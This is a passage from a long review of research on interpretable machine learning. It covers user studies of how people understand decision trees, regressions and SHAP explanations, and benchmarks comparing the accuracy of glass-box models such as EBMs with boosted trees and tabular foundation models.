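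Picking the root is a reasonable answer, because it is the only feature that the tree tests for every house. But it was wrong by the measure of importance that Bell and colleagues used, and they had shown everyone the ranking based on that measure. So the tree diagram seems to have led people away from a correct answer they already had.

Participants also found the glass-box systems more confusing in both surveys, and in the housing survey they felt they understood them less well. In the education survey, the regression caused most of the confusion. Bell and colleagues say in their discussion that there was no difference on any of the four measures, but their own tests show these differences.

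| System in the education survey | People who saw it | Share who reported being confused |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest alone | 69 | 20% |
| Decision tree | 83 | 27% |
| Random forest with SHAP charts | 91 | 38% |
| Linear regression | 77 | 53% |

Confused participants in that survey were worse at anticipating outputs than other participants, except with the plain forest. Bell and colleagues suggest that too much information overwhelmed them. This may be right, but people who dislike formulas may be both more easily confused and more often wrong, whatever they are shown. The exception is based on only 14 confused people.

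The experiment's main weakness is that its questions were easy. Every participant received a ranking of the features by overall importance. In the questions about the plain forest, the rows of the profile were also shaded darker for more important features, so a participant could name the most important feature by picking the darkest row. Predicting an output was not much harder, since a teacher who knows that the first-year grade matters most can guess that a student with a very low one will fail.

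Bell and colleagues compare this to television, which people can use without knowing how the set produces a picture. The comparison is fair, but someone who knows only how to use the remote control can't explain why the screen has gone dark, and a refused loan applicant is in much the same position.

Bell and colleagues acknowledge a further fault in the second question. It showed one profile but asked about the system as a whole, and some participants instead named the feature that mattered most for that profile. Their scores on this question are therefore probably too low.

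### Doing the calculation by hand

Teachers and property workers could rely on what they knew about students and houses. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, prevented this by training models on invented data with features given names like a, b and c. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried.

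Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. The tree appeared as a flow chart. For the other two, people filled in a form that set out every multiplication and addition, so they needed only arithmetic. After working out a model's output for one input, they had to say what the output would be if one feature changed. They could see their earlier numbers, but the form had no blanks for a new calculation.

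| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the first input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Output after one feature changed | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Guessing would give about 50% on each question and 25% on both. This experiment supports the usual view of which models are readable. The tree was clearly easiest, and people who used the network did no better than chance on the question about a changed feature. But the regression wasn't significantly easier to calculate than the network, and people got more than a third of the answers for the regression wrong even though they had the whole model on the screen.

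Some of those errors may come from the form. Its last step asked people to compute

$$\frac{1}{1+2.7^{-\text{total}}}$$

and answer yes if the result was at least 0.5, which happens exactly when the total is zero or more. They could have skipped the exponential and looked at the sign of the total. The tree needed no arithmetic at all, only comparisons such as whether a is below −70. So the experiment compares ways of presenting models as well as the models themselves, and a points score like the lender's would probably have done better than this regression.

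Slack and colleagues also measured difficulty in a way that applies to every kind of model, by counting the operations a computer performs to get the output. In one of their trees, a path with five tests takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32. As the count rose, people took longer, and with trees they also made more mistakes. In some cases they spent over half an hour on a network.

For regressions and networks, Slack and colleagues saw no clear link between the number of operations and the number of mistakes. Every network also needed more operations than any regression, so the results don't show whether the networks were hard because of their structure or their length. Lipton's claim that a compact network can be easier to follow than an enormous tree remains untested, since the experiment included no enormous trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any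 model that takes more than about 100 operations, but only networks took that many.

### Definitions, repetitions and unnecessary tests

Counting operations treats every step as equally hard. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which kinds of complexity people find difficult. They hand-wrote sets of rules about the tastes or illnesses of imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't use outside knowledge. One rule gave dairy or vegetables to an alien who was calm, or who was grumpy on a rainy day.

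Lage and colleagues asked participants to choose a recommendation that followed from a set of rules, check one that somebody else had made, or say whether a change in the circumstances would make a recommendation right or wrong. They varied the number of rules from two to ten, the number of options in each rule from two to five, and how often the same condition appeared.

They found that each additional concept defined for use in the rules slowed people down by about six seconds, compared with about one second for each additional rule. For example, a lender might define an "established customer" as someone who has an old account or has a salary paid in, and then use that term in several rules. Repeating a condition in more rules had no significant effect.

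People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out each concept in full than when a separate line named and defined it. This was surprising because short rules with named concepts look tidier. Lage and colleagues suspect that definitions make the rules harder to scan, since the reader has to look in two places. A designer who shortens a model by inventing new terms may therefore make it harder to use.

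None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people spent longer on difficult rules. Participant selection probably contributed too. Only 367 of the 900 people recruited remained in the analysis, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. Those who remained could already do the task, and even the longest set had only ten rules.

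The task affected accuracy more than the complexity of the rules did. Participants took longest to answer questions about a change in almost every version of the experiment. In the versions that varied the length of the rules, the odds of answering these questions correctly were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds of choosing a recommendation correctly. This matters for explanation because refused applicants usually ask about a change.

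In a laboratory experiment, Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026, *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*) tested how unnecessary steps affect people. They used a rule for soldiers at a checkpoint judging whether an approaching vehicle is hostile. A vehicle with several occupants counts as not hostile. A lone driver counts as hostile if he or she doesn't slow down or if there is some other sign of a threat.

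Each participant learned this rule in one of three forms, all of which give the same answer for every vehicle. The first was a "fast-and-frugal" tree, which stops as soon as the answer is settled and so has four endings. The second was a complete tree, which always goes through all three questions and has eight endings. The third was a table that listed a risk for each of the eight combinations, with an instruction to treat anything above 50% as hostile.

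People learned the fast-and-frugal tree more quickly than the complete tree or the table, applied it more accurately under time pressure, and remembered it better in a later surprise test. Keller and colleagues describe all these effects as large. People with weak numerical skills also remembered the fast-and-frugal tree about as well as everyone else, which wasn't true of the other two.

All eight paths of the complete tree contain at least one unnecessary test, the fault that Izza and colleagues found in trained trees. The path for a vehicle with two occupants, for example, contains three tests, although the first settles the matter. Even when a lone driver slows down and shows no other sign of a threat, the question about occupants is unnecessary, because the classification would be the same with passengers. The fast-and-frugal tree has fewer unnecessary tests because it stops once the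 classification is certain. Izza and colleagues only argued that redundant tests might distract people, but Keller and colleagues provide evidence that such tests do hinder them, even in a tree with only three questions.

Two of the researchers had designed the fast-and-frugal tree in earlier work, so an independent replication would be valuable. People may also have done worse with the table because they had to read a percentage and then apply the 50% rule. However, in a credit-scoring study by Huysmans and colleagues, cited by Lage and colleagues, people were more accurate with decision tables than with other kinds of model. An older theory discussed by Keller and colleagues may explain part of the difference. It predicts that tables suit people who need to look up a single value and trees suit people who need to see how cases are related.

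### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

A tree and a regression are hard to compare fairly because they usually make different predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by changing only what people could see. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression.

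Half of those who had a model saw its weights, and the other half saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. The two-feature version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Apart from one unusual case, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded prediction, so everyone received essentially the same advice.

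The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. The others practised on ten apartments, seeing both the model's predictions and the real prices. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two weights were much better at guessing the model's prediction than the other groups. Going by the reported test statistics, the advantage was about nine tenths of a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. But a later look at the data showed that people who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights and had to learn from the ten examples. A patient person with a calculator could do the eight multiplications, but most participants were presumably estimating, so the six extra weights gave them more to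 get wrong.

People who saw the model's two weights did not follow it more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. People with a model made better estimates than people without one, but for ordinary apartments they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

The last two apartments tested whether people would follow the model when it was wrong. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overvalued it at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this figure than people who couldn't. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, much smaller than the improvement in guessing the model's predictions. It was somewhat larger in a second experiment, in which 750 people valued the same apartments with prices scaled down to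 a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the country.

The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, changed the procedure. People estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, and could revise their estimates afterwards. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the model with the ratio

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

where u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, hears $1,000,000 from the model and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The weight was not significantly higher for the visible two-feature model than for the hidden eight-feature one. Telling people that the advice came from a human expert made no difference either.

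This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that making an estimate first had forced everybody to look at the apartment, whereas in the earlier experiments the weights had distracted people from it. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, half of whom were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The weights again made people worse at correcting the mistakes if they hadn't been warned, but there was no significant difference among those who had.

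In the first two experiments, people wrote down a guess at the model's prediction just before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the weights guessed accurately, which for the traps meant guessing too high, and they may have stuck to those guesses in their own estimates. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the effect remained, so this can't be the whole cause. The distraction account still has only indirect support, since nobody measured what participants were looking at.

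Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that systems could warn users about unusual cases and hide the model's details until users ask for them. But the warning they tested described the exact problem, and a real system can't do that for kinds of mistakes its designers haven't anticipated. Asking people for their own estimate first doesn't require designers to anticipate the mistake, although it takes more time.

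The model's readability did help the researchers themselves find its mistakes. They designed the traps after looking at the weights and noticing that the model overvalued bathrooms, which they point out would have been much harder with a black box. Like the doctors with the pneumonia model, they inspected the model at leisure before anyone relied on it. Their participants had to price one apartment after another, and most had no training in statistics. The experiments are good evidence that showing weights to such users doesn't protect them from a model's errors, but they aren't evidence against reading a model to audit it.

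### Choosing a model and making a diagnosis

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave 796 people a task closer to auditing. In each of ten rounds, participants saw explanations from two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and chose the one they expected to be more accurate in practice. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The New York model was the right choice because the researchers tested both models on New York listings.

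Every explanation was a bar chart of the most important features. Some participants saw bars that described the model itself, which was either a ridge or a lasso linear regression. Others saw SHAP values for a black box. A control group saw bars of random length, which Dinu and colleagues call a placebo. They also used two versions of the data, a "dense" one with 19 features and a "sparse" one with eight more, most of them categories turned into yes/no columns.

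| Correct choices | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The control group scored 60%, yet its charts showed random bars, which contain no information. The charts also gave each model's error on the listing. Always choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right in five rounds out of ten with the dense data and six out of ten with the sparse data, almost exactly matching the control group's scores. Participants were told not to rely on the error alone, but many probably did when they had nothing better.

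Compared with that control group, most of the explanations helped only a little. On the dense data, they raised the score by between three and six percentage points. On the sparse data, SHAP raised it by nine points, while the true weights of the ridge regression lowered it by more than thirteen. The listing people saw also had a larger effect than nearly all of the differences between explanations.

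Dinu and colleagues varied the number of features shown as bars in a chart from 1 to 19, while keeping the model the same, and found no evidence that the number mattered. They present this as a challenge to the result of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, but the two findings are easy to reconcile because the tasks differed. A person choosing between two models can look at the longest bars and ignore the rest, while a person working out a price from a sum of eight terms needs all eight.

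The task was also very hard for beginners. Readers can tell little about a model's accuracy from a list of important features unless they know which features ought to matter in New York. Dinu and colleagues admit that they measured only whether a novice can pick the better of two models from such a list.

Results can be unclear even when the participants are more expert. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung diseases with the help of a prototype conversational AI that presented its reasons in different formats. Decision trees took the least mental effort and flow charts took the most. The clinicians trusted highlighted text the most, and more of them preferred it than any other format. The format had no significant effect on whether their diagnoses were correct.

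The experiment had only 22 clinicians, so it could have detected only a large effect on accuracy. It compared ways of presenting reasons and did not test whether the system behind them was readable. The results suggest that the format people find easiest, the one they trust most and the one that leads to the best decisions may differ. Lage and colleagues cite similar evidence from Bussone and colleagues, who found that very detailed explanations from a medical system made people trust it more but also rely on it too much.

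### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because their questions required different knowledge. Bell and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about familiar things, which people can often answer with a rough idea of which features matter. Participants who saw only a ranking of the features therefore did about as well as those who saw a formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for a price. Knowing only that bathrooms are important isn't enough to arrive at $1.5 million, so seeing the two weights helped a great deal. Slack and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, but their features were meaningless and their participants had no ranking, so participants could answer only by doing the calculation.

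Noticing a mistake requires knowledge that the model doesn't contain. To see that $1.5 million is too much, a person has to think about what someone would pay for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Following the model's arithmetic leads to the same price and makes it look justified. Something similar could happen to a loan officer who confirms that an applicant's points add up to 10 but never asks whether the form was filled in correctly.

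None of these experiments asked people to find the kinds of reason an applicant would want. Slack and colleagues and Lage and colleagues came closest, by asking participants whether a given change would alter the output. This amounts to checking a proposed contrastive reason, but participants did not have to find one themselves or work out which facts guaranteed a prediction. Many people failed even at checking, with the whole model in front of them, so it seems safe to assume that most would need a program to find such reasons in all but the smallest models.

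Most of the models were also small. The apartment regression had at most eight features, the longest set of rules had ten lines, and the checkpoint trees had three questions. Dinu and colleagues showed up to 19 bars from larger regressions, but participants didn't have to work out predictions from them. The only large model in Bell and colleagues' surveys was the random forest, and participants never saw inside it. None of these experiments included a GAM, let alone one with 4,456 terms. Of the versions of the apartment model, people predicted the one with two visible weights best and the one with eight worst, which suggests they would struggle to use thousands of terms by reading them one by one.

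Caruana and colleagues suggested showing doctors only the largest terms for one patient. Such a list looks much like a SHAP chart, so experiments with SHAP charts give some idea of how people might handle it. In Bell and colleagues' housing survey, people found the forest with these charts significantly less confusing than the decision tree. In the education survey there was no significant difference, and more than a third of the people who saw the charts were confused. In Dinu and colleagues' experiment, the charts helped with one version of the data and hardly at all with the other.

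A GAM's terms add up exactly to its score, but a person who sees only six of them can't check the sum and has to trust the program that made the list, as with a SHAP chart.

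## Benchmarks of the accuracy that glass-box models give up

A hospital might like to read its pneumonia model one curve at a time, but not if the model misses patients whom a less readable one would have caught. Researchers have used hundreds of datasets to test the common assumption that a model has to lose accuracy to become readable. The loss is often small, but it depends on how simple the readable model has to be and on the measure of accuracy.

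### Where the belief in a trade-off comes from

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the belief that interpretable models predict less accurately its best-known form in his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He had helped invent both a standard method for growing decision trees and the random forest. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

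Fifteen years later, the American defence research agency DARPA put the same idea into a chart for its explainable AI programme. One axis showed learning performance and the other explainability, with deep learning at one end of a falling line and decision trees at the other. Rudin objects that the chart has no numbers on its axes and doesn't come from any data. She also thinks it leaves out how people build models. An analyst who can read a model may notice that a column in the data is wrong, fix it and train again, so readability can make the final model more accurate.

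In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO, Google and academics from five universities ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. FICO supplied the anonymized credit histories of thousands of people with home equity loans. Contestants had to train a black box to predict who would default, and then explain it. A team from Duke University that included Rudin found after about a week that the task didn't need a black box. Deep neural networks and classical linear models differed in accuracy by less than 1%, a difference that random sampling could have caused.

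The team broke the rules and entered a readable model made up of several smaller ones, with an online tool for exploring it. The entry didn't win. The judges never used the tool because the organisers decided after the deadline not to give them interactive displays. FICO gave the team a separate award after its own evaluation.

Before the organisers announced the winners, they asked the audience to imagine needing cancer surgery. The choice was between a human surgeon who could explain everything but had a 15% chance of killing the patient, and a robot with a 2% chance that could explain nothing. All but one of the people who raised their hands chose the robot. That was sensible given the two options, but the audience wasn't offered a robot that could explain itself, and on the contest's data the readable model was about as accurate as the black box. Rudin wants people to assume that an accurate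 readable model exists until somebody shows otherwise. One credit dataset isn't enough to justify that assumption, but it does show that people sometimes use a black box without checking whether they need one.

### Why readability might cost accuracy or improve it

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse the trade-off without defining interpretability. They suppose that somebody has already decided which models count as readable, and that the training program must pick the one that makes the fewest mistakes on past cases. The error of that model on new cases has two parts:

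$$L(\hat h)=\min_{h\in H}L(h)\;+\;\Bigl[L(\hat h)-\min_{h\in H}L(h)\Bigr]$$

Here H is the set of models the program may choose from, L(h) is the error rate of model h on new cases, and ĥ is the model the program picks. The first part is the error of the best model in the set. Removing the unreadable models can raise this error but cannot lower it. The second part arises because data is limited, so a model can do well on past cases by luck. It tends to shrink when there are fewer models to choose from.

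The first part can be large. Suppose a machine fails whenever exactly one of its two valves is open, and the four combinations are equally common. Opening the first valve causes a failure if the second is closed and prevents one if the second is open. A GAM without pair terms can't represent both effects, so it gets at most three of the four combinations right, however much data it has. Adding a pair term lets it get all four right. But if the machine has three valves and fails whenever an odd number are open, even a GAM with every possible pair term gets at most seven of the eight combinations right.

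The second part matters most when data are scarce. Suppose a lender's score uses thirty yes/no features with whole-number weights from −5 to 5. There are about 5 × 10^33 such scores, counting the possible thresholds. A standard bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the error rate measured on 10,000 past cases is within 6.4 percentage points of the true rate for every score. With a million cases, this falls to 0.64 points. If the program can pick any yes/no rule for the thirty features, the same bound guarantees nothing useful until the lender has more than a billion cases. Such bounds are pessimistic, and large ensembles and neural networks do much better in practice than the bounds imply. But the bounds still show why a restricted model can beat a flexible one on a small dataset.

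The Rashomon set of almost equally accurate models gives a reason to hope that the first part is often small. Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. He noted that there are about 140,000 ways to pick five features out of thirty for a regression. Several of these models may fit almost equally well, and he worried that each would suggest a different explanation of the data.

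Semenova, Rudin and Parr turn this worry into an argument for simple models in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). If many models in a large class are almost as good as the best, some of them are probably simple. Suppose one model in a thousand is that good and the class contains 10,000 simple models. If the simple models were a random sample of the class, the chance that none was that good would be 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000.

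Simple models aren't a random sample, however. In the valve example, every model without a pair term fails, no matter how many good models the larger class contains. Semenova and colleagues also prove a version that replaces random sampling with the assumption that simple models lie close to the complex ones, but that assumption is hard to check for real data. It is also usually impossible to measure the Rashomon set of a large class directly, so the researchers suggest looking for an indirect sign. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well, as they did on the contest data, the Rashomon set may be large and it is worth searching for a simple model.

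### Models with at most seven parts

"Readable" can mean very different things in these arguments. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes nested classes of models, in which scoring systems such as the loan score are a kind of linear model, linear models are a kind of additive model, and additive models are a kind of GAM. The best GAM therefore fits at least as well as the best scoring system, and benchmarks limited to tiny models will tend to show a larger loss of accuracy.

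In one comparison across 90 public datasets with yes/no outcomes, a decision tree, set of rules or logistic regression counted as readable only if it had no more than seven nodes, rules or coefficients, because people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and support vector machines, which separate the two outcomes with a curved boundary. Trees, rule sets and regressions with more than fifty parts also counted as black boxes.

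The comparison defined the "cost of comprehensibility" as the difference in score between the best black box and the best small model, as a share of the better score. Its main score was F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of real positives that it finds. The best black box did better on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%). The difference was small on most datasets, but on a few it was very large, and on a few others the small model was far ahead. The black box's advantage tended to be larger when a straight boundary couldn't separate the outcomes, and smaller when the data contained a lot of irrelevant information.

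These results probably overstate slightly how much accuracy glass-box models give up. For each dataset, the comparison used the glass-box model and the black box that scored best on the test data. It included more types of black box, which gave them more chances to score well by luck. However, the black boxes didn't include boosted trees, which are often more accurate than random forests on tabular data.

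The comparison also included small models trained to copy the best black box's predictions instead of the real outcomes. On average, these copies did slightly better than small models trained directly on the outcomes, possibly because the black box had filtered out some of the noise. There was no significant benefit where a small model was already at least as good as the black box. The "cost of explainability" is how far the copy falls behind the black box, and the "benefit of explaining" is how far it surpasses the small model trained directly. Rudin's objection to using a second model as an explanation doesn't apply if the copy replaces the black box, because the lender would then be explaining the model that makes the decisions.

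*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older work by the statistician David Hand, who also found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. The lost predictive power may matter much more in a hospital than in a mailing campaign.

In *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) looked for a trade-off at every level of complexity. Their models predicted daily bicycle counts in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and new bike lanes. For each type of model, they usually trained one version with few parameters, one with many, and one with tuned settings. They then ranked the models from most to least readable, first by type, using rankings in earlier papers,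 and then by number of parameters.

Among the readable models, the less readable ones tended to predict better, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (A correlation of 1 would mean that every step down in readability improved the predictions.) R², a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.004 with each step. Among the black boxes the correlation was −0.05, so giving up still more readability brought no clear benefit. When Obster and colleagues included only the tuned models, the correlations were 0.38 for the readable models and 0.2 for the black boxes.

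The versions with few parameters explain part of this, because a model that deliberately leaves out useful information will be both easier to read and less accurate. The ranking is also partly a matter of opinion, as Obster and colleagues acknowledge, and bicycle traffic in four cities may not resemble other data. But the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that most of the accuracy given up for readability is lost by making an already readable model very small.

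### Larger readable models

GAMs should therefore lose less accuracy than seven-part models. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. The researchers searched widely for good settings for every model, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

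The word "strict" makes this conclusion easier to accept, because a strict trade-off would mean that every gain in readability lowers accuracy. A few datasets on which a GAM matches the black boxes are enough to refute that. GAMs could still be slightly less accurate on average, and much less accurate on particular datasets, but the conclusion does refute the claim that only black boxes can be highly accurate.

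Accuracy can also depend on the choice of readable model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 with a number to predict and 79 with a yes/no outcome. They trained no black boxes for comparison, so their results can't show how much accuracy readable models give up. When the task was to predict a number, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula by combining arithmetic operations and simple functions, usually did best. For yes/no outcomes, the methods had no stable ranking, and the measurable properties of a dataset didn't reliably predict which method would do best.

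If a company finds a large accuracy gap between a boosted-tree model and a linear regression, it has measured the accuracy lost by assuming straight-line relationships, and an EBM might close most of the gap. For yes/no outcomes, a company would have to try several readable models on its own data to see how much of the gap they close. Billa and colleagues also describe an "interpretability tax" in computing time, because methods that search for a very compact model take much longer to train. The extra time is easily manageable for a lender training one model, but it adds up for someone who retrains every night.

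### A test with 442,067 people

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a 2022 American national health survey with 442,067 respondents, many more than most benchmark datasets have. Of these respondents, 5.7% said they had been diagnosed with a heart attack at some time. The task was to identify them from their answers to other questions.

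Two of the models were tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables of data. They take the new training data as part of their input and make predictions without further training. The score was AUC, here the chance that a model ranks someone who has had a heart attack above someone who hasn't.

| Model | Kind of model | AUC with all 39 features | AUC without two suspect features |
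|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | linear | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| EBM | GAM with pair terms | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL | tabular foundation model | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |
| TabPFN v2 | tabular foundation model | 0.8905 | 0.8395 |

The two suspect features were an earlier diagnosis of angina or heart disease and a chest scan. People often get these because of a heart attack, so a model that uses them isn't much help in screening, a problem known as target leakage. Removing the two features lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models.

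Bin Tareaf and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 0.005 as unimportant. The EBM was 0.001 behind TabICL, so out of a thousand random pairs of people, TabICL would put about one more in the right order. The EBM passed the test against all nine other models. When the researchers applied versions of the 2022 models to the 2023 survey without retraining, the EBM scored 0.8395 and TabICL 0.8411, so the difference remained small. The EBM took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

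Their conclusion that "transparency cost nothing measurable" is fair for this survey. But all ten models scored within 0.0045 of each other, a range narrower than the margin, and logistic regression was only 0.0035 behind the best. The EBM's curves and pair terms added just 0.0025 to what a weighted sum achieved. The survey evidently contains little that a complicated model could use and a simple one couldn't, so it isn't a hard test of whether an EBM can match black boxes.

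The researchers also tested whether a readable model helps to correct unequal detection rates. With a single cut-off for everyone, the EBM found 75% of the women who had had heart attacks and 89% of the men. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the average gap from 12.8 to 4.3 percentage points. Some of the gap remained because other features still carried information about sex. Adding a separate baseline for each sex reduced it to 1.0. However, using a different cut-off for each sex did about as well, and this also worked for XGBoost, a black box. An auditor can see exactly what was changed in the edited EBM, but narrowing the gap didn't require a readable model.

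The EBM had a clearer advantage in explanation. The researchers used the exact contributions of its terms to check the post-hoc methods, and found that LIME recovered only about six of the EBM's ten most important features. A hospital that chose XGBoost for this task would gain no accuracy and would have to rely on post-hoc estimates like LIME's to explain predictions.

### EBMs on current leaderboards

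EBMs do less well on leaderboards that cover many kinds of data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) kept 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and rejected the rest for reasons such as duplication, leaks, tiny size or having no real prediction task. It then tested sixteen models in the same way, trying up to 200 settings for most of them and combining the best versions of each into an ensemble.

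The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model gains points when it beats another on a dataset, and a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times out of eleven. A random forest with standard settings has a rating of 1000. The third column below converts each rating into an expected share of wins against the EBM. The last column compares each model with the best method on each dataset and shows how much lower the best method's error was, on average.

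| Tuned and ensembled model | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM | Average shortfall from the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 83% | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 80% | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1489 | 76% | 7.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 71% | 9.1% |
| TabPFNv2 (tabular foundation model) | 1414 | 67% | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1292 | – | 14.4% |
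| Random forest | 1201 | 37% | 14.9% |

The EBM beats the random forest, the black box that Breiman gave an A+ for prediction, but loses to boosted trees about three times out of four. TabPFNv2's rating understates its performance, because it couldn't handle the larger datasets and Erickson and colleagues used the standard random forest's results for those instead. On the datasets it could handle, TabPFNv2 was the strongest model by a wide margin.

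Elo counts wins regardless of their size, so it can make a small but consistent disadvantage look large. The last column shows the size of the loss better. Suppose the best method for a dataset has an AUC of 0.90, which counts as an error of 0.10. A model with the EBM's average shortfall would have an AUC of about 0.883, and one with CatBoost's about 0.892. The difference of 0.009 is nearly ten times the EBM's deficit in the heart-attack survey, but a hospital might still accept it in exchange for a model that its doctors can check.

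Some of the gap probably comes from missing interactions, since an EBM combines at most two features at a time, while boosted trees can combine as many features as a tree has levels. The ratings don't show which effects each model missed, so they can't confirm this.

The tuned EBM in the table may also be less readable than its name suggests. It is an ensemble of EBMs with different settings, each trained on several parts of the data. If it averages the members' scores, the result is still a GAM, because averaging the scores just averages the curves. If it averages their probabilities, as ensembles of classifiers usually do, its score is no longer an exact sum of curves. For a bank that wanted to keep one readable EBM with standard settings, the more relevant entry is the one rated 1202. Even that entry combines eight models, because Erickson and colleagues used eight for every method except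 the foundation models.

Black boxes have improved since then. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, an overview, says that tabular foundation models may now beat boosted trees, and names RealTabPFN v2.5 as the best of them on the TabArena leaderboard. According to *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, the newest foundation models win about 83% of the time on *TabBench V2*, a benchmark of 189 classification tasks from the Paris company NeuralkAI. That benchmark compares them with boosted trees and tuned neural networks, not with GAMs, so it shows only that an EBM now has stronger competition.

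*Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets, including some with cases ordered in time or grouped, such as repeated visits by the same patient. Openly available foundation models did well with up to 100,000 training rows, but tuned traditional methods beat them on larger or grouped data. A team with two million insurance claims should therefore compare an EBM with boosted trees before considering foundation models.

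All these leaderboards give every model the same finished table of data. Erickson and colleagues note that better features could improve the results and change the ranking. Rudin argues that readable models help analysts find mistakes and build better features. The leaderboards leave out that work, so they can neither confirm nor refute her argument. To test it, researchers would have to give similar teams of analysts the same raw data, have some use readable models and others black boxes, and compare what they had built after a month.

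### One housing model and two measures of accuracy

Bell and colleagues, whose surveys tested how well people understand different models, also measured the accuracy of those models and several others. In predicting whether a house would sell for at least $645,000, the best black box was right 89% of the time, and the best readable model was nearly as accurate, at 88%.

But a tax office can't inspect every house. Bell and colleagues assumed that it could inspect a quarter of them, and measured what share of the quarter each model ranked highest really belonged in the expensive group. The share was 0.85 for XGBoost and 0.78 for the best readable model, a decision tree. The dataset has about 21,600 houses, so inspectors who followed XGBoost would visit about 380 more houses that belonged in the expensive group than those who followed the tree. On the education data, where the task was to pick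 students for extra tutoring, XGBoost and logistic regression both scored 0.77.

The two housing figures for XGBoost are hard to reconcile. The price limit seems to mark off the most expensive quarter of the houses, since a baseline that learned nothing was right 75% of the time. If 85% of the houses XGBoost ranked in the top quarter belonged there, 3.75% of all houses would be wrongly included and another 3.75% wrongly left out. Answering yes for that quarter and no for the rest would then be right 92.5% of the time, yet XGBoost's reported accuracy is 89%. The same calculation for the random forest gives 89%, which matches its reported accuracy. Either XGBoost used a poor cut-off for its yes/no answers, so its accuracy understates how well it ranked houses, or the figure of 0.85 is too high.

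XGBoost was also the only black box that outscored the readable models. The random forest scored 0.78 and extra trees, a similar method, scored 0.77, so neither beat the decision tree. The readable models were trees and linear models, with no GAMs, so the experiment doesn't show whether an EBM would have matched XGBoost.

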